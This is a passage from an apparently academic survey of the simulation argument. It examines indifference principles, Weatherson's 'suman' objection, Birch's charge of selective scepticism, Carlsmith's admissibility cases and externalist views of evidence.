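Another of Weatherson's cases exposes a flaw in Elga's definition of similarity. Dr Evil puts Dakota and 999 duplicates of her in a thousand cells whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so Elga's principle requires her to give equal credence to being in any cell and being in the next one. Applied from cell to cell, the principle would require her to be as confident of being in the red cell as in the green one, even though she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson thinks Elga could avoid this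 by counting two situations as similar only when they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Neighbouring cells would then no longer count as similar.

Elga worries about one consequence of his conclusion. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. When the message arrived, he would probably be one of those brains, so he should not surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and he could then make millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he doesn't treat this as a refutation.

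### A rule for every property

Exact duplicates are a special case. Bostrom's principle also covers people whose experiences merely belong to the same broad type, and it is here that Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), found the most trouble. He argued that Bostrom's defence of the principle, with its appeal to genes, relies on something more general. For any property Φ, if f(Φ) is the fraction of humanlike observers who have it, the general rule is

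Cr(I have Φ | f(Φ) = x) = x.

If the rule is that a reasonable person's present credence that she has a property should always match the share of people who have it, the rule is clearly false. In Weatherson's example, a woman called Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does, and the general fraction shouldn't override what she knows about herself.

Weatherson shows that the rule leads to a contradiction even if it applies only to properties that a person does not know whether they have. In his example, Rat stubbed her toe last night while listening to Go-Betweens bootlegs, watching baseball, drinking beer, rocking in her chair and thinking about the simulation argument. Let C be the property of having had an experience almost exactly like that. Rat knows that she has C and that almost nobody else does. Weatherson then defines an odd property, being a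 "suman".

| | Has had experience C | Has not had experience C |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | Suman | Not a suman |
| Simulated | Not a suman | Suman |

Suppose Rat knows that more than 90% of people are simulated. Almost all of those people lack C, so at least 85% of people are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. The rule therefore requires a credence above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman. So her credence that she is both must be above 0.75. But anyone who is both lacks C, so her credence that she has C must be below 0.25, even though she knows she has it.

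The obvious remedy is to exclude "suman", but the reason for excluding it also leaves the rule unable to support Bostrom's principle. Rat knows that if she is a suman, she must be one of the rare unsimulated ones, so Weatherson tries excluding any property for which a person has more specific information of this kind. This excludes "simulated" too, because Rat also knows that if she is simulated, she is one of the rare simulated people with C.

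The problem resembles one devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. The form of the two predicates doesn't explain why, because one can define "green" in terms of "grue", just as one can define "simulated" in terms of "suman".

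Finally, the rule might govern only a person's prior, before they take into account anything distinctive about themselves. Weatherson thinks this version could be right, but Bostrom's principle follows from it only if Rat's evidence has no bearing on whether she is simulated. Philosophers who think evidence includes more than experience can deny that a simulated person would have the same evidence. Weatherson also points out that two observations can each be irrelevant on their own but relevant together. Suppose that among both simulated and unsimulated rooms, half have a white lamp and half have white walls. The two features occur independently in unsimulated rooms but always occur together in simulated ones. Learning that the lamp is white doesn't change the odds that the room is simulated, and neither does learning that the walls are white, but learning both doubles the odds, which would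 raise a credence of 50% to about 67%.

Weatherson suspects that the argument also rests on a simple fallacy. We have no reason to think that C is more or less likely in a simulated life than in an unsimulated one, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is equally likely, which the argument requires. He concludes that Rat may be very confident that she is unsimulated without violating any norm of reasoning, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated.

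### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom's reply to Weatherson, *The Simulation Argument* (2005), addresses the challenge from predicates like "grue". The principle he defends concerns only which observer one is, not every property, and it applies only when one has no information about that.

This removes the spaghetti westerns, but "suman" is harder to exclude because asking whether Rat is a suman is also asking which observer she is. Excluding it therefore depends mostly on the condition that she has no relevant information, and Weatherson's point was that we cannot tell from the form of the two properties which information is relevant.

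Our beliefs about people's lives might give us a reason to treat C as irrelevant to whether Rat is simulated, rather than to whether she is a suman. C is irrelevant to whether she is simulated only if the experience is equally common in simulated and unsimulated lives. If 90% of people are simulated, C is irrelevant to whether she is a suman only if the experience is 81 times as common in unsimulated lives. Nobody has a reason to believe that about stubbed toes and baseball, and anyone who generally treated such evidence as irrelevant to being a suman would have to believe it about every rare experience. Simulators who wanted to reproduce their ancestors' lives would presumably include stubbed toes at about the usual rate.

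That makes "simulated" a far better candidate for the principle than "suman". It doesn't establish that the rates are exactly equal, so Weatherson still has some reason to suspect a fallacy. It also means that the principle, when applied to people with different experiences, depends on an assumption about what simulators do.

### The box factory

An older reason to distrust indifference principles is that their answers depend on which quantity you apply them to. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and you know nothing else about how it chooses their size, the probability that the next cube has a side of no more than half a metre depends on whether you treat all side lengths or all volumes as equally likely.

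| Quantity treated as evenly spread | What the cube must satisfy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side, from 0 to 1 m | Side of at most 1/2 m | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, from 0 to 1 m² | Area of at most 1/4 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume, from 0 to 1 m³ | Volume of at most 1/8 m³ | 1/8 |

All three descriptions apply to the same cubes, so the probabilities can't all be right. Not knowing the size doesn't determine which quantity to use.

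Bostrom claims that his restriction avoids paradoxes of this type, and he is right about the white rooms. You know from the sign what the world is like, and are unsure only which of the ten people you are. People are counted in whole numbers, and no equivalent of squaring or cubing would change the count. Giving equal credence to being each person therefore has a definite result, at least when the number of people is finite.

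The restriction also prevents people from applying the principle to the fraction f itself, which would give inconsistent answers. If f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 50% chance that simulated observers are at least as numerous as unsimulated ones. If the ratio R of simulated to unsimulated observers is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to a million, the chance is 99.9999%. This is the same problem as the box factory, and Bostrom's principle avoids it by taking f as given. We have to use physics, guesses about motives and a prior to estimate how likely each value of f is.

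Even after the world is fixed, there is some choice about what to count. Suppose that the nine simulated people exist for ten minutes each and the unsimulated person for ninety, and that nobody can tell one minute from another. Counting people gives a 90% chance of being simulated. Counting minutes gives 50%, because the simulated lives total ninety minutes and so does the unsimulated one. Elga's centred worlds include a time as well as a person, which favours counting minutes, whereas Bostrom's formula counts people. The two methods agree if simulated lives are as long as unsimulated ones, and differ if they are shorter. This is a much smaller problem than the box factory's, since moments of experience at least exist in the world, but the word "observer" does not settle whether to count people or moments.

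Bostrom also distinguishes his principle from the one behind the doomsday argument, in which our early place in history is evidence that humanity will probably die out sooner than we expect. That argument requires us to reason as if we were a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though we know roughly when we live. His own principle applies only when we don't know which group of people we belong to.

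### How much indifference does the argument need?

Most of these disputes are about whether your credence in being simulated should exactly equal f, the share of observers who are simulated, but the simulation argument needs only a weaker claim. Carlsmith states the core claim this way: if you know only that you belong to some class of observers and that most of its members are simulated, your credence in being simulated should be high. For many purposes, an even weaker claim is enough, namely that if f is very close to 1 and you have no other evidence, you should not be confident that you are unsimulated.

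Consider someone who favours the unsimulated life, giving k times as much credence to being any given unsimulated person as to being any given simulated one. If there are R simulated people for every unsimulated one, their credence in being unsimulated is

k / (k + R).

Suppose there are R simulated observers for every unsimulated one, and a person thinks they are k times as likely to be any given unsimulated observer as any given simulated one. Indifference is the case where k is 1. If R is 10,000 and k is 100, the person's credence in being unsimulated is still only about 1%. To reach 50%, k has to be 10,000, and if R rises to a billion, k has to rise to a billion too. A modest preference for the base level makes little difference, and a preference that grows in step with the number of simulations looks like a way of protecting a conclusion already reached.

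Weatherson's sets of probabilities lead to the same result for people in indistinguishable situations. He requires that if a probability function is in the set, so is the function you get by swapping the people around. If the white rooms had no numbers and one function in your set gave 0.95 to your being the unsimulated person, another would have to give 0.95 to your being a particular simulated person, and so at most 0.05 to your being unsimulated. You might have no definite credence, but you couldn't be confident that you were unsimulated. Weatherson can still allow Rat to be confident only because her experiences are not shared, or because she has evidence beyond them.

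Shared experiences are rare outside thought experiments, so an ordinary person has to assume that their own particular experiences don't favour being simulated or unsimulated. Many small errors in that assumption could add up. Suppose a person's life contains a hundred independent details, each 10% more common in unsimulated lives than in simulated ones. Together they would favour being unsimulated by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, enough to cancel an R of 10,000. The errors might equally go the other way, or partly cancel out, and we have no good way to find out which.

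### Mara's missing memories

Mara has far fewer such details. She can't appeal to a toe she stubbed last night or to anything else in her past. Apart from her science, she has only bare walls, a table, a lamp and a few minutes of thought. If the world contains another person in a room that looks the same, with the same science and the same gap in her memory, Elga's principle applies directly. World B contained one simulated and one unsimulated person in her state, so under the principle her credence that she is simulated should be 0.5. If there were 10,000 simulated people in that state and one unsimulated person, it should be about 0.9999.

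Mara also avoids part of the dispute about Al. He has to discount his vivid memories of being Al, because he knows his duplicate would have them too. Mara has no such memories to discount, since she remembers no earlier life that could tell her which person she is.

Losing her memories does not in itself make it more likely that she is simulated. It takes away evidence that might have distinguished her from other people, and leaves her to rely on the share of people in her state who are simulated. Her general knowledge of science is a better guide to the share among all humanlike observers than to the share among women with amnesia in bare rooms. These shares are equal only if her state is equally common in simulated and unsimulated lives, as the case has assumed so far. But if R is 10,000 for people in general and her state is ten times rarer among simulated people, R for people like her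 is still 1,000, and 99.9% of them are simulated. To be confident that she is unsimulated, she would need evidence that a state like hers hardly ever occurs in a simulation, and she has none.

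## Can one keep the science and set aside what one knows about oneself?

Mara has no evidence about where she came from, but most people have a great deal. To reason as she does, they have to keep their physics and ignore that evidence. Birch calls this selective scepticism. He argues that Bostrom's conclusion depends on it and that we have no good reason to adopt it.

### Three claims that can't all be true

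Birch first sets out what the argument is meant to establish. In Bostrom's three alternatives, either p is close to 0 (almost no civilisations mature), i is close to 0 (almost none of those that do want to run simulations), or f is close to 1 (almost everyone like us is simulated). A person's credence in the third must therefore be at least 1 minus their credence that one of the first two is true. Combined with the indifference principle, this sets a minimum for their credence that they are simulated:

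Cr(simulated) ≥ Cr(simulated | f ≈ 1) × (1 − Cr(p ≈ 0 or i ≈ 0)).

The indifference principle sets the first term on the right to about 1. Someone with credence 0.7 that p or i is close to 0 must therefore have a credence of at least about 0.3 that they are simulated. Birch disputes this minimum without trying to prove that we are unsimulated.

He then picks out two assumptions behind the argument and adds a third claim of his own.

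1. Good Evidence: science supports claims about the fundamental physical limits of computation.
2. Impoverished Evidence: my evidence doesn't support any empirical claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real human hands.
3. Parity of Evidence: I am in at least as good a position to know what I am physically made of as to know the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that a mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulations. He also needs Impoverished Evidence for his comparison with junk DNA, where your credence that you carry a sequence should equal the share of people who carry it, but only because you have no other evidence. If the sequence affected something you could observe, you would look at that instead.

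Good Evidence and Impoverished Evidence are in tension, but they contradict each other only if we add Parity. If I have good evidence about what a planet-sized computer could do, and my access to facts about my own body is at least as good, then I also have good evidence about my body, and Impoverished Evidence is false. Bostrom therefore has to give up one of the three claims.

Parity is most obviously true of everyday claims, since anyone is surer of having hands than of how many operations a second a planet could perform. But Birch's example is a claim about *real* hands, as opposed to simulated ones, and seeing one's hands does little to support it, because simulated hands would look the same. Likewise, we learn from experiments how computers behave in the world we observe, but concluding that computers at the base level have similar limits takes a further step. So the two kinds of evidence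 seem about equally good for everyday claims and about equally open to doubt for claims about the base level. Bostrom can't apply the everyday standard to computing and the stricter one to hands without explaining why.

### Giving up one claim at a time

Birch first supposes that Bostrom gives up Impoverished Evidence. The three alternatives still stand, since they depend only on the science. But people would then have evidence that they are flesh and blood, so they would have no reason to base their credence that they are simulated on the share of simulated observers. They could accept that f is close to 1 and still think it very unlikely that they are simulated. The argument would then support a conclusion only about the universe, not about ourselves.

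Giving up Good Evidence is more promising. Bostrom could no longer rely on his estimates of computing power, but he could reason by cases. Either I am simulated or I am not. If I am not, the physics I observe is the real physics, and the three alternatives follow. That leaves four possibilities: I am simulated, p is close to 0, i is close to 0, or f is close to 1. I could be simulated without f being close to 1. If computing at the base level is much harder than it looks from here, my simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate me.

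Birch objects to this version for three reasons. To be confident that one of the four possibilities is true, Bostrom would have to rule out demons and brains in vats without also ruling out simulation, and it is hard to see how he could. This version also gives up the appeal to empirical evidence that made the original argument new. Finally, a scientific realist has little reason to accept an argument that begins by doubting science.

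The third complaint is about the mathematics. From the four possibilities we can derive only

Cr(if I am unsimulated, then f ≈ 1) ≥ 1 − Cr(p ≈ 0 or i ≈ 0).

To restore a minimum credence in being simulated, Bostrom needs a new indifference principle: given that f = x if I am unsimulated, my credence in being simulated should be at least x. Birch tests this principle on the junk DNA example. Suppose someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the 60%. If you do, you have evidence about your own case and shouldn't rely on the percentage alone. Either way, Birch sees no reason why your credence that you carry the sequence should be at least 60%.

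### An error, and what it moved

This last step contains an error. In the Less Wrong discussion thread *Paper: On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, the commenter Benja proved that the new principle follows from the original one, which Birch had granted for the sake of argument. "If I am not a carrier, then 60% of people are carriers" is true if either 60% of people are carriers, or some other percentage are and I am one of them. In the first case, my credence that I am a carrier should be 0.6, by the original principle. In the second, I am certainly a carrier. If the two cases are equally likely, my credence should be 0.8, and however likely each is, a weighted average of 0.6 and 1 can't be less than 0.6.

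Birch joined the discussion, accepted the proof and said that he should have formulated the principle differently. His corrected version also takes into account whether a person's evidence about f is accurate. He thinks accurate evidence is much more likely if the person is unsimulated, and this can make a large difference. Suppose that f really is 0.99, and that evidence about f is accurate for 90% of unsimulated people but only 1% of simulated ones. A person who learned both that f was 0.99 and that their evidence about it was accurate should then have a credence in being simulated of

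(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52.

Benja replied that rewriting the principle couldn't save the objection, because the printed version, together with near-certainty in the four possibilities, was already enough for Bostrom's conclusion. A credence is supposed to reflect everything a person knows. If something they know is evidence that they aren't simulated, then the original indifference principle is false for them, and Birch should say so. Benja's example was a gene that gives its carriers black hair. If you have red hair, hearing that 60% of people carry the gene shouldn't make you 60% confident that you do.

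Benja seems to be right about the logic. Birch's third complaint fails as published, and his correction amounts to denying that the indifference principle applies to people with evidence like ours. His first two complaints are unaffected. Like any fixed preference for the base level, the correction matters less as simulated people become more numerous. The factor of 90 in the example would make little difference if there were a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one.

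### When selective doubt is reasonable

Bostrom's remaining option is to give up Parity, and Birch considers three defenses of this. One is to claim that the limits of computation are the same whatever a computer is made of, so that we can discover them even from inside a simulation. But Bostrom himself says that exotic materials such as plasma or nuclear matter might compute faster than ordinary ones. The limits also depend on the laws of physics, which could be different outside the simulation.

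The second defence is more modest. A real computer must be at least as powerful as any virtual computer it runs, so if we are simulated, we could study the computers around us to learn the minimum power of the one running our simulation. Birch answers that simulators could make an observer believe in a powerful virtual computer without building one, just by giving that observer the right experiences. A simulated person could safely infer only that at least one civilisation was able to run at least one simulation, whereas Bostrom's argument requires vast numbers of simulations.

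The third defence draws on Elga's duplicates. A person and their duplicate live in the same world, so the same laws of physics are true for both, and either can doubt which of the two they are without doubting the laws. Birch accepts that selective doubt could be reasonable here on three conditions:

- one of the two is unsimulated and the other is simulated;
- the unsimulated one has justified beliefs about the limits of computation, acquired through accurate experiences;
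- both have the same beliefs and the same evidence, which some philosophers deny is possible.

The person can keep all of their beliefs about the world only if the match is exact. Suppose I know that my duplicate's experiences are just like mine except for the colour of bananas. If I can't tell which of us I am, I can no longer be sure what colour bananas are. Birch thinks it very unlikely that posthuman simulations would duplicate anyone's experiences exactly, so he also considers a looser condition, that simulated and unsimulated people have equally accurate evidence about the limits of computation, even if they differ in many other ways. Not knowing which of them I am might then make me doubt my beliefs about bananas, but not my beliefs about computing.

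This looser condition would be enough for Bostrom, but Birch sees no reason to believe that it holds. Posthumans might enjoy creating people whose apparent physics allows far more computing than the real physics does. Birch may be too pessimistic about ancestor-simulations, since simulators who wanted to re-create their own history would presumably want the simulated scientists to make the same discoveries as the real ones. But we would need some reason to think that our simulators, if we have any, were trying to re-create their history.

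Mara comes closer to meeting Birch's conditions than an ordinary person does. Parity is false for her, because she can state the limits of computation but knows nothing about where her hands came from. If she knew that her world contained one unsimulated and one simulated woman in exactly her state, and that the unsimulated one had learned her science honestly, she could doubt which of them she was and still keep the science. If she knew only that simulated people were common, she would need the looser condition, and she can't learn from anything in the room whether it holds. Her lack of evidence about her body clears her of selective scepticism, but it doesn't improve her evidence about computing.

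### What admissibility requires

The dispute between Birch and Benja came down to whether a person's other evidence affects the probability that they are simulated. Carlsmith states the condition formally. Let Pr be the reasoner's prior. An observer class is admissible if

Pr(simulated | all my evidence, f = x) = Pr(simulated | I am in the class, f = x).

On the right, I know only that I belong to the class and what share of it is simulated, while on the left I also know everything else I know. If f is strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only when the rest of my evidence is equally likely for simulated and unsimulated members of the class.

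One extra fact can make my credence that I am simulated differ from the fraction of my class that is simulated. Suppose I belong to a class of 1,000 people, 999 of them simulated. If I know nothing else, I should be 99.9% confident that I am simulated. Now suppose I learn that the stars I see exist in full detail even when nobody is looking at them, and that this is true for the unsimulated member and only one of the simulated ones. Two people fit what I know, and one of them is simulated, so my credence should drop to 50%. If I learned that it was true for none of the simulated members, my credence should drop to zero.

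Carlsmith calls facts like this admissibility blockers. Obvious examples are "I have two unsimulated hands" and "all the simulated people live in the future". The stars are a more awkward example for Bostrom, because his estimate of the computing power needed assumes that simulators leave out distant stars and the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. A person who really knew that these things existed in full would therefore have strong evidence of being unsimulated. By ordinary standards, we have better evidence that the stars are real than that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second. Relying on the second claim but not the first is another case of selective scepticism, this time between two scientific claims.

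### Squids, books and specks of light

Four cases help show which evidence can break admissibility. The first is a variation on the white rooms, and nobody needs to dispute its conclusion. You wake as a human and read a sign that you trust completely. According to the sign, there are ten people in ten white rooms, all with identical signs. Nine are simulated squid-people with tentacles for arms, and the tenth is an unsimulated human. Before you look at your body, you should be 90% confident that you are simulated. Once you see your human hands, you can be sure that you are not.

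In the second case, you are an office worker who gets most of your science from a trustworthy world government. The government announces that the universe is finite and that humans are the only life that will ever develop in it naturally. It has decided never to simulate humans. Once the technology is ready, it will run exactly a billion simulations of squid civilisations at roughly our stage of history. The squids' own governments will announce plans to simulate some other animal, but our government will switch off each simulation before its squids can carry out those plans.

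If you believe all this, you conclude that nearly every creature that seems to live early in its civilisation's history is simulated, but that you are not, because you have hands. Carlsmith suspects that this conclusion is unreasonable, though many people accept it as reasonable. You have no tentacles, so you can't be one of the squids in the announcement, but you might live in a different world, where some other species simulates humans and has their governments make false announcements about squids. He thinks the announcement gives you little reason to believe you are in the world where it is true rather than the one where it is false. This argument depends on which priors are reasonable.

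In the third case, the government decides to simulate its own past. It will run a billion ancestor-simulations on planet-sized computers, each simulation taking about 10^36 operations. It can't recover every detail of history, and it tells you that nobody in the simulations will have the same books on their shelves as you do. It also assures you that the stars you see are real. You look at your bookshelf and conclude that you are not simulated.

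Logically, this is no worse than looking at your hands in the squid case. If you accept the whole announcement, your books prove that you are not simulated. But it is hard to believe that a row of ordinary paperbacks could settle the question. Bostrom would presumably want you to accept what the government says about computers but doubt what the same government says about your books and the stars.

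The thought experiment "Specks of light" makes such evidence look weaker still. In it, you have built a scanner that records the body and brain of anyone in a certain white room. You are now in that room, about to press a red button. According to the sign beside it, if you are unsimulated, the button will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like yours, each facing the same button. If you are simulated, it will do nothing. Carlsmith says he couldn't comfortably press the button in the belief that he was unsimulated.

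Now suppose the scanner has a small flaw and can't copy the random specks of light in your visual field. You notice a speck near the top and reason that none of the simulated people will see it, so you must be the original. Then you find a note in which a graduate student explains that the flaw has been fixed. If the speck was good evidence, the note should change your mind completely. Carlsmith doubts it should make any meaningful difference. If he is right, exact duplication matters less than Elga's principle suggests.

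### Can we draw a line between the cases?

Carlsmith's best guess is that the last three cases should be treated alike, and that the simulation argument works in all of them. He would like to find a relevant difference between the ancestors and the squids, because it seems odd that someone with human hands can't answer the argument by saying "all the simulated people are squids", but he hasn't found one. If the argument fails in all three cases, he thinks you should probably also feel safe when the copies are exact, which he finds hard to accept.

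It is easier to distinguish the first case from the other three. We can ask what would happen if everyone in the story reasoned the same way.

| Case | What seems to show that you are unsimulated | What simulated people conclude by the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nine squids and a human | Your hands | That they are simulated, which is true |
| Only squids in the future | Your hands | That they are unsimulated, which is false |
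| Imperfect ancestor-simulations | Your books | That they are unsimulated, which is false |
| Flawed scanner | A speck of light | That they are unsimulated, which is false |

In the first case, the squids read the sign, see their tentacles and correctly conclude that they are simulated. In the second, a billion squid civilisations hear that only some other animal will ever be simulated, look at their own tentacles and are falsely reassured. The simulated ancestors are falsely reassured in the same way by their own bookshelves, and the copies in the white room by their own specks.

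This test doesn't prove that you are simulated in the last three cases. A method that misleads other people might still be right for you. For example, a brain in a vat would be misled by trusting its senses, and that gives the rest of us no reason to distrust ours. But the brain in a vat may not exist, whereas in these cases your own account of the world implies that a billion other people or civilisations use your method and get the wrong answer.

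The test also gives a fairly definite answer in a case that Carlsmith finds unclear. In this case, the government announces ancestor-simulations but promises to put a tag in every simulated person's visual field, marking them as simulated. You see no tag. If the announcement is true, everyone who looks for a tag gets the right answer, so this resembles the first squid case. Carlsmith hesitates because you know about the tags only from the announcement. Simulators could make simulated people without tags and have the simulated government tell them that all simulated people have one. This worry doesn't come up in the first squid case, because we assumed that you trust the sign completely.

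Birch's looser condition suggests another way to separate the cases. The copies in the white room share your knowledge of how the scanner works, so doubting which of them you are gives you no reason to doubt that knowledge. Simulated ancestors probably share much of their simulators' science, if the simulators care about accuracy. You have less reason to expect this of invented squids. So even if your evidence doesn't show in any of the three cases that you are unsimulated, you have better grounds for keeping your science in some cases than in others.

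### Could you be a simulation that your own descendants make?

Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, argues that evidence of simulated people is no reason to think that he is one of them. He begins by building a similar argument that he is a freak observer, one that formed in a random fluctuation instead of through evolution and growth. The two conclusions conflict, which suggests that something is wrong with the reasoning behind both.

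One way to defend this is to point out that the simulated people would live in our future. Forecasts about computing suggest that our descendants will be able to run simulations, and anyone in those simulations would live on machines that nobody has built yet. I can't be one of those people, just as I can't be my own great-grandchild, so evidence that there will be many of them doesn't show that I am simulated.

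The scientist at the red button can reason the same way. She hasn't pressed it, so the people it will create don't exist yet and she can't be one of them. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can be a product of a button they have yet to press. But a simulated scientist is the product of a different button, which somebody else pressed before her experiences began, and the button in front of her does nothing. She too believes, correctly, that she hasn't pressed her button, so being right about this doesn't show that a scientist is unsimulated.

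Carlsmith replies that this refusal to doubt one's own location would mislead a great many people whom the scientist expects to share her world. He would be uneasy even if the button had only a 10% chance of being pressed, because he couldn't give 10% credence to a world with a billion copies of his experiences and also be almost certain that he was the original. This is an appeal to intuition, and someone determined to trust their sense of where they are could reject it without contradicting themselves. But they would have to accept that a billion people with exactly the same experiences were mistaken to trust that sense just as firmly.

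Crawford's objection is stronger against the popular version of the argument, in which we learn that our descendants will run simulations and conclude that we are probably in one of them, than against Bostrom's formula, which counts people across all civilisations. For that count, our own prospects are useful as evidence of what civilisations like ours tend to do, and so of what an earlier one may already have done. Mara can use only Bostrom's version, because she doesn't know when she lives or whether she will have descendants, and so can't place the simulated people in her own future.

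### Real and assumed ignorance

An ordinary person can pretend to be in Mara's position for the sake of a calculation. In the white rooms, you could ignore the number on your hand, work out that you were 90% likely to be simulated, and then take the number into account. This is fine as long as you do return to the evidence you ignored. Mara has no such evidence to add, so her calculation ends there. An ordinary person has to add a lifetime of particular knowledge, and can keep the original answer only if the observer class is admissible, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

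Particular knowledge can be very strong evidence. If you knew only that you were one of 7.7 billion people, and that a hundred of them lived on a certain street, the odds against your living there would be about 77 million to one. Yet people who live on that street are rightly sure of it, because they can see their own front doors, and people on other streets see different ones. Carlsmith points out that evidence this strong is quite common. But a simulated person on a simulated version of the street would see the same door, so seeing it is strong evidence of which street you live on and very little evidence of whether the street is simulated.

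People can also have good reason to stop relying on what they seem to know about themselves. Carlsmith imagines learning that aliens have been moving people's brains into vats while they sleep, and that most human brains are now in vats. You would have to be much less confident that you still had a body, however solid your hands felt. But you could still trust your physics, because you learned it before the aliens arrived, when you certainly had eyes and went to a real school.

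That would be selective doubt with a good reason. Someone whose whole life had been simulated would be in a different position, because their school would have been simulated too. An ordinary person who doubts that their hands are real but still trusts the physics they learned would need some reason to think that whoever simulated the school had taught its pupils the physics of the outside world.

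## Do simulated and unsimulated reasoners have the same evidence?

People who treat seeing their own hands as evidence that they are unsimulated have to explain why a simulated person couldn't do the same. Some philosophers answer that the simulated person lacks that evidence because she isn't seeing any hands.

### One hand and two observers

Ines, an unsimulated woman, is looking at her hand. A computer is running a simulated woman to whom everything seems exactly as it does to Ines. Both think "this is a hand of flesh and bone", and on the usual view only Ines is right.

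Internalists about evidence hold that the two women have the same evidence. *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* defines internalism using non-factive mental states, which a person can be in even if they are wrong about the world. Believing that it is raining is non-factive, while knowing it is factive, since nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't. For internalists, people who share all their non-factive states share all their evidence, even if their surroundings differ. On this view, Ines's evidence is roughly that she seems to see a hand.

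Externalists hold that a person's evidence depends partly on their surroundings. On Timothy Williamson's version, a person's evidence is exactly what they know. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson describes the two cases that epistemologists usually compare. In the good case, a person knows that they have hands, while in the bad case they are a handless brain in a vat and only seem to themselves to know that they do. If evidence is knowledge, the person in the good case has evidence that the brain lacks.

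Suppose that "I have a hand of flesh and bone" is one of the things Ines knows. It is then part of her total evidence E, and it can't be true of a simulated person, so

Pr(simulated | E) = 0.

This is much stronger than a fixed preference for the base level. Enough simulated people would outweigh that preference, but no number of them can outweigh evidence that a simulated person has no chance of having. Ines's counterpart has poorer evidence than Ines does, but can't tell that it is poorer.

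Scientific practice gives externalism some support. A chemist citing her evidence will say that the sample melted at 80 degrees, not that it looked to her as if it did. Colleagues who never saw the sample can then use the same evidence. Internalists have to treat the melting point as something the chemist inferred from her evidence.

### Can you just look?

Weatherson used this view to criticize Bostrom's simulation argument in 2003. The argument requires a person's evidence to be about equally likely whether or not they are simulated. He argued that seeing a dagger provides different evidence from having a simulated experience of a simulated dagger, just as it provides different evidence from hallucinating one. The simulated person may not notice the difference, but this undermines his objection only if people always know exactly what their evidence is, which he thinks implausible.

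Weatherson added a version of the argument that applies to some internalists. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine identified evidence with the stimulation of the sense organs. If part of Ines's evidence is that light is stimulating her eyes in a certain way, her counterpart, who has at most simulated eyes, can't share that evidence. Bostrom therefore needs evidence to depend on conscious experience alone, and Weatherson didn't think Bostrom had shown that it does.

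In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson argued against the idea that if simulated people can't tell that they are simulated, unsimulated people can't tell that they aren't. He gives the example that he can safely walk down steep steps after two martinis. After four he can't, but he also can't tell that his abilities have changed. It doesn't follow that after two he can't tell that the steps are safe. Similarly, a rock can't distinguish its state from ours, but we know that we aren't rocks.

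One reader, Daniel Elstein, replied that if you can't tell you're drunk when you are, you can't tell you're sober when you are. But the examples do show that you can be unable to recognise one state and still recognise the other. They differ from Ines's case, though, because four martinis damage a person's judgement and a rock has none. Ines's counterpart reasons exactly as well as Ines and differs only in what causes her experiences. To apply the examples to her, Weatherson needs his claim that only unsimulated people can see tables, and that what one sees is part of one's evidence.

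Weatherson openly assumes that he is unsimulated. He thinks this is fair because Bostrom starts from our ordinary beliefs and tries to talk us out of one of them, so an opponent can rely on that belief until Bostrom succeeds. He grants that the same move would beg the question against a sceptic. In his 2005 article on Elga's duplicates, Weatherson likewise says that raising Williamson's theory against Elga without arguing for it would beg the question. He claims only that Elga's principle will appeal to fewer philosophers than it might seem to. John Campbell, for example, thinks that two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences because they are seeing different cups. If Campbell is right, Elga's principle about people with indistinguishable experiences may be true but hardly ever apply.

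### When most zebras are holograms

Bostrom's 2005 reply, *The Simulation Argument*, relies, without rejecting externalism, on the fact that perception can fail to give us knowledge when we have reason to distrust it. If we knew that almost everyone like us was simulated, we would be in a "special circumstance in which illusions are ubiquitous". We should then distrust our senses only about how we are physically implemented. Ines could still trust her eyes about how many fingers she was holding up.

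Epistemologists call information of this kind a defeater. In the first of a series of examples in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers imagines a reliable authority telling you that half the world's population, chosen at random, has just taken a drug without noticing and is now hallucinating normal-looking surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if you didn't take the drug and the cat is real, you should be only 50% confident that you are seeing one.

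Suppose you know that nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms. Even if you are looking at a real zebra, you should be 90% confident that it is a hologram. The same is true if the holograms are confined to nine countries out of ten and you have no sign that your country is an exception. Chalmers then replaces countries with whole worlds and zebras with tables. If every apparent table is simulated in nine worlds out of ten, you should be 90% confident that the table you see is simulated.

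Most externalists can accept these verdicts, because they already allow other evidence to defeat what perception provides. Chalmers names one exception, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. She has defended what she calls a radical option, on which potential defeaters don't destroy knowledge. A visitor looking at a real zebra might still know that it was a zebra after hearing about the holograms. By extension, Ines might know that she was unsimulated while also knowing that 90% of people with experiences like hers were simulated. But even on this view, it would be unreasonable for her to believe that she was unsimulated.

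### A universe that may only look old

Chalmers's examples all stipulate that you have learned what share of people are deceived, but nobody has told us that most people are simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, has to address this gap and can't simply adopt Bostrom's reply, because his argument concerns the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people and doesn't assume that simulated people are in the majority.

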